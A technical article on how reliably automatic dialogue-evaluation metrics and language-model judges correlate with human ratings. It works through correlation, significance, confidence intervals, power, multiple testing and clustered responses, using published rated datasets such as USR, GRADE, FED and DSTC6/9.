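# How reliably dialogue metrics correlate with human ratings: effects of generator, dataset, rating protocol and sample size

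## How a dialogue metric is checked against human ratings

An automatic dialogue metric scores the quality of a conversation, or of one reply in it, without a person rating the text. The simplest metrics count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. Others are neural networks, and in recent years many researchers have used a large language model as a judge by prompting it to grade the conversation. Metrics matter most for open-domain dialogue, which is conversation on any subject with no set task, because success there can't be measured by whether a task was completed, such as booking a ticket.

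Human ratings are a better guide than automatic metrics, but they take time and money. According to *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021), research groups therefore usually collect them only for the final evaluation and use metrics to tune their systems until then. But at ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, the system that led on the automatic metrics did worse when people rated it (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*).

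Researchers usually trust a metric because its scores correlate with human ratings of the same text. Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists of scores move together. Yeh and colleagues describe how researchers collect these ratings. They train a generator, which is any system that writes the responses to be scored, on part of an existing collection of conversations. The generator then responds to conversations from another part of the collection, and people rate the responses. The resulting rated dataset contains contexts (the conversation so far), responses (the next turn) and a human score for each response.

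A dialogue metric is a function f(c, r, g) that scores a response r using its context c and a reference g, which is the reply a human gave at that point in the original conversation. Reference-free metrics need only c and r. A metric is judged by the correlation between its scores S for n responses and the human ratings Q of the same responses.

### A worked example with five responses

Suppose raters give five responses average scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives the same responses 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Both lists have a mean of 3.

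| Response | Human rating | Metric score | Human minus mean | Metric minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | -2 | -1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | -1 | -2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line. It is the sum of the products of paired deviations divided by the square root of (sum of squared human deviations × sum of squared metric deviations). Here that is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the lists share an order, by applying the same formula to the ranks of the scores. The scores in this example are already ranks, so Spearman is also 0.8.

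If the metric gives response 4 a score of 20 instead of 5, its mean rises to 6, the products sum to 23, the squared metric deviations sum to 250, and Pearson drops to 23 / √2500 = 0.46. The order has not changed, so Spearman stays at 0.8. Pearson can also be higher than Spearman. If the metric's scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 15, the best response ranks first but the other four are in reverse order. Spearman is 0, yet Pearson is 0.55 because the one extreme score belongs to the best response. The two correlations also differ on real data. For the word-overlap metric BLEU on a large set of Twitter replies, Yeh and colleagues got a Pearson correlation of 0.13 and a Spearman correlation of 0.30.

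The 0.8 above is a turn-level correlation, in which each response is one point. In a system-level correlation, each point is one generator, with its average human rating and its average metric score. If generator A wrote responses 1 and 2, B wrote response 3, and C wrote responses 4 and 5, the average human ratings are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the average metric scores are the same. The system-level correlation is therefore 1, even though the metric puts A's two responses in the wrong order, and C's two as well.

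Suppose the same five responses were divided differently among the generators, with 1 and 4 from A, 2 and 5 from B, and 3 from C. The human averages for A, B and C would be 2.5, 3.5 and 3, and the metric averages would be 3.5, 2.5 and 3. The system-level correlation would then be -1, while the turn-level correlation would still be 0.8. A team choosing between two chatbots needs the system-level correlation, and a team filtering candidate replies needs the turn-level one.

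The dialogue-level correlation falls between the two and has one point per conversation. For the interactive track of DSTC9, the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge, Mehri and colleagues collected 200 conversations with each of 11 systems and had three raters judge each conversation as a whole. These data give 2,200 points for a dialogue-level correlation and 11 for a system-level one.

### What the metrics compute

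Word-overlap metrics came to dialogue from machine translation and summarization. BLEU, the best known, is the share of the response's n-grams (runs of n neighbouring words) that also occur in the reference, lowered if the response is too short. METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Embedding metrics replace words with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A neural network assigns these so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. One version averages the vectors of the response and those of the reference, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages. BERTScore matches each reference word with the nearest word of the response, using vectors from the language model BERT, which vary with the surrounding sentence. Other versions compare the response with the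 context and need no reference (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2022, *Relevance in Dialogue*).

Comparison with a single reference suits translation much better than conversation, because a source sentence leaves a translator fairly little freedom, while a conversational turn allows many different replies. Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, give an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply accepts with enthusiasm for a film about Turing, while the system's reply declines and suggests doing something active. The system's reply is perfectly good, but it shares no words with the reference and has a different meaning, so a metric that compares embeddings would also score it poorly.

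Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) was early to document its effect, finding that word-overlap metrics correlated very weakly with human judgement on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical support chat. Nonsense can also score well on word overlap. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) used a string of the ten most common tokens in one dialogue collection as the reply to every context. The string scored 25.6 on F-1, another word-overlap measure, 3.6 points above a trained generator.

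More references help somewhat. For DSTC6, an earlier round of the same challenge, Hori and Hori (2017), in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6*, had ten crowdworkers write an extra reply to each context and scored every response against the closest reference. No set of references can include every good reply, though, and most newer dialogue metrics don't use references.

The dialogue metric USR starts from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and fine-tunes it on the dialogue collection in question. One sub-score is the probability that RoBERTa assigns to the response's words, masked one at a time. Others come from versions of the model trained to tell the true next turn from a random one. A regression combines the sub-scores into an overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted this regression to their own raters' scores, so its weights depend on human judgement,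 although they call USR unsupervised.

GRADE (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) scores coherence, meaning how well a response follows from its context. One branch of its network encodes the two texts with BERT. The other builds a graph that links keywords in the context to keywords in the response, and weights each link by 1 divided by the number of steps between the two words in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. In training, the network sees a true response with score s and a similar but false one with score s̄. The loss is max(0, s̄ − s + 0.1), which reaches zero once the true response leads by 0.1. Huang and colleagues concede that training only determines which response should score higher, whereas raters place responses on an absolute scale.

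Likelihood-based metrics use a language model's probabilities more directly. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced FED, which uses the probabilities that DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, assigns to possible follow-ups. For each of eighteen qualities, the researchers wrote a few positive and negative follow-ups, such as a remark that the last turn was very interesting or really boring. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the positive follow-ups minus the sum for the negative ones. Pang and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities of the response's own words given the preceding turn, and rescale the result so that the lowest 5% of responses score 0.

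A language-model judge grades a dialogue in response to a prompt. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) gives a typical prompt, which defines fluency, coherence, common sense and overall quality, states the scale for each, supplies the dialogue and requests the four scores in a fixed format. Two widely used variants are LLM-Eval, which scores all the qualities with one prompt, and G-Eval, in which the model first writes out evaluation steps and the final score is an average over repeated runs.

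### The recurring rated datasets

Studies in this area often reuse the same small group of rated datasets. The table gives their makeup as their builders describe it, except that the split of the GRADE ratings comes from Yeh and colleagues and the HUMOD entry comes from Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network, a Transformer is the design behind current language models, and a ranker picks an existing reply from a pool instead of writing one.

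| Rated dataset | Source of the dialogues | Generators | Rated items | Scale and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | Crowdworkers chatting about supplied facts | One Transformer under four sampling settings; two human replies | 360 responses to 60 contexts | Overall 1–5; 3 researchers each |
| USR-PersonaChat | Crowdworkers playing a given persona | LSTM language model, LSTM sequence model, memory network; two human replies | 300 responses to 60 contexts | Overall 1–5; 3 researchers each |
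| GRADE-ConvAI2 | Persona chats | Transformer generator, DialoGPT, two rankers | 600 responses | Coherence 1–5; 8–10 crowdworkers |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | Everyday English conversations | Transformer generator, Transformer ranker | 300 responses | Coherence 1–5; 8–10 crowdworkers |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues | Conversations about emotional situations | Transformer generator, Transformer ranker | 300 responses | Coherence 1–5; 8–10 crowdworkers |
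| HUMOD | Film scripts | None: the scripted reply and a random human one | 9,500 responses to 4,750 contexts | Relevance 1–5; 3 crowdworkers |
| Pang and colleagues' DailyDialog set | Everyday English conversations | One LSTM under three sampling settings | 200 responses | Coherence 1–5; 10 crowdworkers |
| FED | People chatting with a bot or another person | Meena, Mitsuku, a human | 372 responses, 124 dialogues | Overall 1–5; 5 crowdworkers |
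| DSTC6 | Customer service on Twitter | 19 submitted systems, a baseline, the human agent | 42,000 responses to 2,000 contexts | Overall 1–5; 10 crowdworkers |
| DSTC9 (interactive) | Volunteers who came through Facebook advertisements | 11 systems | 2,200 dialogues | Overall 1–5; 3 crowdworkers |

Papers report different item counts for the same dataset. Mehri and Eskenazi left out the original human reply when testing metrics, because a reference-based metric would compare that reply with itself. Later studies therefore list 300 and 240 items for the two USR sets. For FED, three rated turns in each of 124 conversations make 372 responses, but Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz count 375 and Yeh and colleagues list 500 items.

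### What changes from one check to the next

The generator determines how much the responses differ in quality. In USR-TopicalChat, the newly written human replies average 4.80 out of 5 and the four Transformer variants average between 2.29 and 2.76, so much of a metric's correlation comes from distinguishing human replies from those of weak models. When responses differ little in quality, the correlation falls, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In the five-response example, keeping only the three best responses, with ratings 3, 4 and 5 and metric scores 3, 5 and 4, lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 even though the metric is the same.

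The dataset determines the subject matter, style and amount of context. Yeh and colleagues counted an average of 236 words of context in USR-TopicalChat and 14 in Pang and colleagues' dataset. The choice of dataset also determines how similar the test is to a metric's training data. GRADE was trained on DailyDialog and USR on Topical-Chat, and Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz warn that a metric and a generator trained on the same conversations may learn the same patterns.

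The rating protocol covers who rates, on what scale, with what instructions, and how the ratings are combined. The table includes results from three questions (overall quality, coherence, relevance) and panels of three to ten people. These choices affect rater reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that would recur with other raters from the same pool. Removing outlying ratings affects it too. For FED, Mehri and Eskenazi dropped the rating furthest from the mean of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest rating always meets that condition unless all five agree, so the rule removes one rating whenever the raters disagree.

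Most pairs of rows in the table differ in generator, dataset and protocol. GRADE-DailyDialog and GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues come close to differing only in dataset, because they use the same protocol and the same two types of generator on different conversations.

Sample size then blurs whatever differences remain. A correlation over 200 responses, or over 11 generators, would come out differently on a fresh draw even if nothing else changed. Researchers have several tools for judging by how much:

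- A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero.
- A confidence interval is a range of values for the true correlation, built so that 95% of such ranges contain it.
- Power is the probability that a study of a given size detects a real effect of a given size.
- The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data with replacement many times and recomputing the correlation each time.

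## What a p-value and a sample size say about one correlation

Researchers who publish a correlation between a metric and human ratings usually add a p-value, or a star that shows on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls. The calculation needs only the correlation r and the number of rated items n:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

If the true correlation is zero, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is a bell-shaped curve centered on zero. The p-value is the share of the area under that curve that lies at least as far from zero as the observed t. In the worked example with five responses, r was 0.8, so t = 0.8 × √(3 / 0.36) = 2.31 and p = 0.10. This correlation is not significant by the usual convention, which requires p to be below 0.05. Statistical software generally applies the same formula to Spearman correlations.

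### How small a significant correlation can be

For a given r, t grows roughly with the square root of n, so a larger rated dataset makes smaller correlations significant.

| Rated items | Smallest correlation with p < 0.05 | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 600 | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| 2,200 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

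The last column is r squared, the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line prediction from the metric's scores accounts for.

Yeh and colleagues star the correlations that are not significant, and their stars match these thresholds. On USR-TopicalChat, which has 300 responses, the metric DialogRPT has a significant Pearson correlation of 0.120 and a non-significant Spearman correlation of 0.105. On DSTC9, which has 2,200 conversations, the Spearman correlation is 0.043 for the metric QuestEval and 0.042 for the metric MAUDE. Only QuestEval's is significant, although a difference of 0.001 has no practical meaning.

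Significance stars are least informative on DSTC6, the largest dataset in their comparison. PredictiveEngage, a classifier of how engaging a response is, has a Pearson correlation of 0.043 with the ratings there. With 40,000 responses, t is 8.6 and p is below 10⁻¹⁶, so this correlation is unstarred, as is BERTScore's 0.369. "Significant" here means only that the true Pearson correlation is probably not zero. A correlation of 0.043 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, a metric with this correlation would put two randomly chosen responses in the same order as the raters 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. PredictiveEngage's Spearman correlation is 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero even with 40,000 responses. The responses also share only 2,000 contexts, so they provide less independent evidence than the formula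 assumes.

### How large a useful correlation is

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a way to put a value on the size of a correlation. People rate a random subset of the items and a language-model judge scores all of them. The judge's average error on the subset then serves to correct its average over the whole set. Each human rating in this design does the work of

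1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

ratings, where ρ is the true correlation between judge and raters, m is the number of items that people rated and N is the total. When N is much larger than m, a correlation of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.04, so 100 human ratings plus any number of automatic scores are worth 104 human ratings. A correlation of 0.043 makes them worth 100.2.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2 (about 0.45). On the six datasets with reference replies, the highest turn-level correlation Yeh and colleagues found for any single metric was 0.57.

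Even a high correlation doesn't make it safe to replace human raters and run a significance test on the raw automatic scores. Arawjo simulated studies that compared equally good systems in this way. On ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when standard measures of agreement between judge and raters were 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers commonly describe as almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a small systematic preference, such as one for longer responses, can produce a significant difference. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) derives how many human and automatic ratings a study needs for a chosen power, and recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of items where the model predicts them poorly.

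### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval separates size from precision, which a p-value mixes together. The standard method, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, first transforms the correlation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Across repeated samples, z is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and the inverse transformation converts its endpoints back to correlations.

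For r = 0.20 over 100 items, z is 0.203 with a standard error of 1/√97 = 0.102, so its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.402. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is 0.00 to 0.38. The result is therefore compatible with a true correlation near zero, which would make the metric useless, and with one of 0.38, which would put it among the better metrics on most of these datasets. With 1,000 items, the same r gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.26, about a third as wide.

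The interval is −0.28 to 0.99 for the five-response example and 0.033 to 0.053 for PredictiveEngage on DSTC6. A larger sample would make the PredictiveEngage estimate more precise, but the correlation would still be too weak to be useful.

The method's approximation assumes that pairs of scores are independent and follow a joint normal distribution (*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*). Averages of a few ratings from 1 to 5 follow that distribution only roughly, and responses to a shared context are not independent.

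### Power

Power can be worked out before anyone collects a rating. To have an 80% chance of finding p < 0.05 when the true correlation is r, a study needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

items, where z is the Fisher transformation of r, 1.96 belongs to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to the 80% power. For a true correlation of 0.3, z is 0.310 and n is 85. For 0.2 the answer is 194, and for 0.1 it is 783. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of items.

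These figures are easy to confuse with the smaller ones in the table of smallest significant correlations. A correlation of 0.20 is just significant with 100 items. But if the true correlation is 0.20, the observed one will fall below 0.20 about half the time, so a study with 100 items has only about 50% power to detect it.

Most of the evidence on power in language research concerns a related question, whether human ratings can show that one system is better than another. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 such comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these experiments, 69% had people rate 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to several large sets of ratings to estimate how much raters and items vary, then generated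 artificial ratings for two systems with a known difference. Power was the share of these simulated experiments in which a significance test found the difference. With three raters, 100 items and the variation typical of most of their datasets, power was below 80% unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argue that the problem is worse than the 2020 simulations suggest. Those simulations treat the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and raters may not use the scale that way. Howcroft and Rieser instead model each rating as reflecting a continuous hidden quality, and estimate the cut-off points between categories from the data. They simulated 100 experiments for each combination of raters, items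 and effect size, and analysed every one both ways. The ordinal model detected real differences more often throughout, and did about as well with 50 items as the conventional one with 100. Neither team simulated correlations between a metric and ratings, so the factor of two doesn't apply directly to them, but Pearson correlation, unlike Spearman, also treats the steps as equal.

Summarization research offers more direct evidence about metrics. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) collected about 22,000 rated summaries. When two systems differed by one to two points on a word-overlap score, statistical power was about 0.20 with 100 items and about 0.50 with 500. They also compared 50 automatic metrics and variants with their ratings, and the larger set of items narrowed the confidence intervals on the metrics' correlations.

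Statistical practice has changed little. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts, with dialogue the most common task. Only 9% reported any statistical measure of confidence, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The median sample was 170 items. With that many items, a test of a metric's correlation with human ratings reaches 80% power only if the true correlation is at least 0.21.

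*JUDGEBERT* (2025), which proposes a metric for whether two legal sentences mean the same, is an exception because it reports a figure for power. Using the online script from Card and colleagues, it gives a power of 0.33 for its two best metrics, so the test would miss a real difference of the assumed size about two times in three. How much this adds to the p-value depends on where the assumed size came from. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the effect observed in the same experiment, because the result is only the p-value in another form.

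### Why small studies overstate correlations

Low power hides real correlations and tends to exaggerate the ones that reach significance. Suppose a metric's true correlation is 0.10 and a team tests it on 100 responses. A positive result is significant only if the observed correlation reaches 0.20, so every significant positive result is at least twice the true correlation. The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, using Fisher's approximation and the same true correlation.

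| Rated items | Power | Average correlation among positive significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8% | 0.43 | 8% |
| 100 | 17% | 0.25 | 1% |
| 300 | 41% | 0.15 | under 0.1% |
| 783 | 80% | 0.11 | under 0.1% |

Statisticians call an exaggerated estimate a Type-M (magnitude) error and an estimate with the wrong sign a Type-S error. In an example from Card and colleagues, two classifiers agree on 90% of a 500-item test set, and the new one is truly better by 2 percentage points. Power is about 25%, and the comparisons that reach significance overstate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

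The distortion enters the literature when researchers publish only significant results. If they do, small studies should show larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern among the 2019 comparisons and found only a slight, non-significant tendency in that direction (p = 0.32), so they could draw no firm conclusion.

A correlation of 0.43 from 30 responses deserves less trust than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, particularly if it comes from a paper that introduces the metric. Anyone who plans a follow-up study assuming a correlation of 0.43 would also choose too small a sample, since the sample-size formula gives only about 40 items.

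### Non-significant results and differences between datasets

A result with p above 0.05 doesn't show that a metric is unrelated to human judgement. On the 300 responses of GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues, BERTScore has a Pearson correlation of 0.046, which Yeh and colleagues mark as not significant. The 95% interval is −0.07 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with either no correlation or a modest one.

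Showing that a correlation is close to zero needs a different procedure, called equivalence testing. The researcher first decides which correlations would be too small to matter, for example those between −0.1 and 0.1, and then checks that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. The interval is usually a 90% one, because the check is then equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a range of −0.1 to 0.1, this needs about 270 items even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. DSTC6 has enough items, and the metric HolisticEval has a Pearson correlation of 0.001 there, with an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.01, so its correlation is practically zero. PredictiveEngage's correlation of 0.043 is statistically significant, but it passes the same check and is therefore also negligible.

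Confusion is common when a metric does well on one dataset and badly on another. BERTScore's correlation on GRADE-DailyDialog is 0.129, which is significant, and it is tempting to conclude that BERTScore works on everyday conversations and fails on emotional ones. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, a software package for comparing correlations, describe this inference as a fallacy that is widespread in neuroscience, and *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls the habit of testing each correlation separately and comparing the outcomes "current malpractice". The two correlations need a single test of the difference between them. For independent datasets that test is

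(z₁ − z₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

where z₁ and z₂ are the Fisher transformations. The result is significant if it lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. For BERTScore it is (0.130 − 0.046) / 0.082 = 1.02, with p = 0.31, so these data give no good reason to think that the metric behaves differently on the two datasets.

Differences between correlations are hard to establish even with fairly large samples. In an example with invented data, Diedenhofen and Musch compare a correlation of 0.32 in a group of 291 people with one of 0.20 in a group of 334. The test gives p = 0.11, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.26. By the same arithmetic, a study needs about 1,380 items in each dataset to have 80% power to distinguish a true correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.2. Of the turn-level datasets described earlier, only DSTC6 and HUMOD have that many.

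Two metrics scored on the same responses need yet another test, because both correlations involve the same human ratings and so are not independent.

### Many tests and one reported result

The 0.05 threshold limits the chance of a false positive to one in twenty for a single planned test, but metric studies rarely run just one. Suppose a team developing a language-model judge tries three prompts on each of two models, compares the scores with human ratings of three qualities, and computes both Pearson and Spearman correlations. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 correlations. If none of the judges' scores were related to the ratings and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. With 100 rated responses, the largest of 36 such correlations would average about 0.21, which would be significant if the team reported it alone.

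The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 36 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 36 = 0.0014. With 100 items, the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.32, and with 300 items, from 0.11 to 0.18. The correction also reduces power, so the team now needs 400 items instead of 194 to detect a true correlation of 0.2 with 80% power. PredictiveEngage's result on DSTC6 would easily remain significant, because the correction does not test whether a correlation is large enough to matter.

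Surveys of metrics involve far more than 36 tests. The FED dataset has ratings of 18 separate qualities, and Yeh and colleagues apply 12 metrics to it. With both coefficients that makes 432 correlations, of which about 22 would be significant by chance if no metric were truly correlated with the ratings. They assign stars using a 0.05 threshold without correcting for the number of tests, so a lone unstarred value near the threshold is weak evidence.

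Correcting for many tests can also change the comparison between datasets. Yeh and colleagues report turn-level correlations for 21 metrics on both GRADE-DailyDialog and GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues. The test for a difference, applied to their Pearson values, gives p < 0.05 for five metrics (USR, USL-H, QuestEval, DialogRPT and HolisticEval), compared with about one expected by chance. All five have a higher correlation on GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues. However, the smallest p-value is 0.009, and a Bonferroni correction for 21 tests requires 0.0024, so none of the differences is significant after correction.

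That case also shows a weakness of the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary when the tests are related. Metrics that score the same responses are related, as are three prompts given to the same model. Arawjo gives the example of a grid of eight models and five prompts, which yields 780 pairwise comparisons on the same items. In simulations of small evaluations, two less strict methods did well. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that pairwise hypotheses constrain one another. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated, and Arawjo recommends it only for 30 or more items.

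Readers can't correct for multiple tests without knowing how many the team ran, and papers seldom report the prompts that failed in development. Arawjo notes that tools built on language-model judges rarely separate the data used to tune the judge from the data used to validate it. Separating the two sets removes most of the problem. A team with 600 rated responses can compare all its prompts on 300 of them, pick one prompt, one quality and one coefficient, and compute that single correlation on the other 300, where the ordinary threshold of 0.11 applies.

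## Correlations over few systems, repeated contexts and rival metrics

The formulas for a single correlation assume that every point is independent. A system-level correlation may have only two to five points, while a turn-level correlation often has hundreds that aren't independent because they share contexts and generators. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten rated datasets, and their tables contain examples of both problems.

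### Rankings of two to five generators

GRADE-DailyDialog and GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues each have two generators. A straight line passes through any two points, so the system-level correlation is 1 if the metric and the raters put the generators in the same order, and -1 if they don't. Yeh and colleagues star all the Pearson values for these datasets as not significant. The Spearman values are also all 1 or -1, but they have no star, as if they were significant. The usual p-value formula gives zero divided by zero for two points, so the software probably returned no p-value and the script that added the stars skipped those cells. Yeh and colleagues do warn that system-level correlations over two systems are "much less informative".

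On GRADE-DailyDialog, the metric GRADE has the second-highest turn-level Pearson correlation, 0.278, but a system-level correlation of -1. BLEU has a turn-level correlation of 0.075 and a system-level correlation of 1. Of the 21 metrics that score single responses on this dataset, 9 have a system-level correlation of 1 and 12 have -1, about the split that coin flips would give.

With more generators, counting the possible rankings gives an exact p-value, which the published tables do not include. Four generators can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If a metric is unrelated to the ratings, all 24 are equally likely. One matches the raters' order and one reverses it, so a metric that ranks the generators exactly as the raters do has an exact two-sided p-value of 2/24.

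| Generators | Possible rankings | Exact p-value of a perfect ranking | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | GRADE-DailyDialog, GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | USR-PersonaChat, GRADE-ConvAI2 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | USR-TopicalChat |

No Spearman correlation over four generators can therefore be significant at the 0.05 level. The two four-generator columns nevertheless contain 11 correlations without a star, all exactly 1 or -1. The usual formula for t divides by 1 − r², which is zero when r is 1 or -1, so t is infinite and p comes out as 0.

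USR-TopicalChat has five generators, counting the newly written human replies as one. A Spearman correlation of 0.9 means that the metric ranked them in the same order as the raters, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The usual formula gives t = 0.9 × √(3 / 0.19) = 3.58 and p = 0.037, which is below 0.05, so the value has no star. But 5 of the 120 possible rankings reach 0.9 or more, and another 5 reach -0.9 or less, so the exact p-value is 10/120 = 0.083. Of the eleven metrics with an unstarred Spearman value in this column, nine have 0.9, and only the two with a perfect ranking, QuestEval and RUBER, pass the exact test.

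A single outlying generator can dominate a system-level Pearson correlation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) lists such outliers among the problems with system-level Pearson values. The human replies in USR-TopicalChat are an outlier of this kind, because raters scored them far above the four Transformer models. Suppose the four models had average ratings of 2.30, 2.45, 2.60 and 2.75 and the human replies had 4.80, while a metric gave the models 2.75, 2.60, 2.45 and 2.30 and the human replies 4.80. The metric would rank the four models in reverse order, and its Spearman correlation with the ratings would be 0, but its Pearson correlation would be 0.95 (p = 0.015).

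The published columns contain similar cases. On USR-TopicalChat, DialogRPT has a Pearson correlation of 0.944 and a Spearman correlation of 0.600. On USR-PersonaChat, BERT-RUBER has 0.958 and 0.200. When four pairs of unrelated scores follow a normal distribution, every Pearson value between -1 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-value for BERT-RUBER is 1 − 0.958 = 0.042. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) recomputed metric correlations for the best ten story generators, then for progressively fewer, down to the best four. For most of the rated criteria, the correlations fell and then rose again, which illustrates how unstable they are over so few systems.

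DSTC6 and DSTC9 have the most generators. Yeh and colleagues give 11 for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but the datasets' own descriptions and the stars marking nonsignificant correlations fit 20 for DSTC6 and 11 for DSTC9. A Pearson correlation has to reach 0.44 to be significant with 20 generators, or 0.60 with 11. HolisticEval's 0.010 on DSTC6 has no star, which must be a mistake. The highest correlation on DSTC9 is FlowScore's 0.907 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98). PredictiveEngage's is 0.809 (0.41 to 0.95), so these data aren't enough to tell which of the two ranks chatbots better.

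FlowScore's dialogue-level correlation on the same conversations is only 0.147. Averaging 200 conversations per generator cancels most of the noise in the individual scores, so a metric that judges single conversations poorly may still rank generators well.

### Responses that share a context

The 300 responses in USR-TopicalChat answer only 60 contexts, with five responses to each. Raters may give all five responses lower scores when a context is harder to answer well. A metric can also score all five higher or lower together, for instance because it compares them with the same reference. Each additional response to the same context then adds less information than the first.

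The standard correction for an average is Leslie Kish's design effect, which *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) gives as 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of items per group and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike the items in a group are. With five responses per context and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so 300 ratings estimate an average only as precisely as 100 independent ratings would.

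A correlation suffers less. It depends on the products of paired deviations, as in the worked example with five responses, and two responses to one context have similar products only if both their metric scores and their ratings are alike. If metric and ratings are otherwise unrelated, the similarity of the products is the similarity of the metric scores, ρx, times the similarity of the ratings, ρy. Economists use the same kind of correction for regression slopes and call it the Moulton factor (*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives the general form). The approximate number of independent items is

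n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy)

With both similarities at 0.5, the 300 responses count as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 150. If the five responses to each context had identical metric scores and identical human ratings, they would count as 60, one per context, matching the limiting case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If either similarity is zero, all 300 count.

With 150 items instead of 300, the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.16. Three Pearson correlations reported as significant on USR-TopicalChat would then no longer be significant: DialogRPT's 0.120, FED's -0.124 and HolisticEval's -0.147. On DSTC6, which has 20 responses per context, the same similarities would reduce the effective sample size from 40,000 responses to about 7,000. The t-value of PredictiveEngage's correlation of 0.043 would fall from 8.6 to 3.6, so the correlation would remain significant, though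 it is negligible in size.

The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, because Yeh and colleagues don't report how similar the scores within a context are. In USR-TopicalChat the ratings within a context are probably less similar than that, since one response in five is a human reply that raters score about two points above the rest. But the same gap also groups the responses by generator, with 60 in each group. Even if the similarity within a generator were only 0.2 for both the metric scores and the ratings, the formula would give 300 / (1 + 59 × 0.04) = 89 independent responses.

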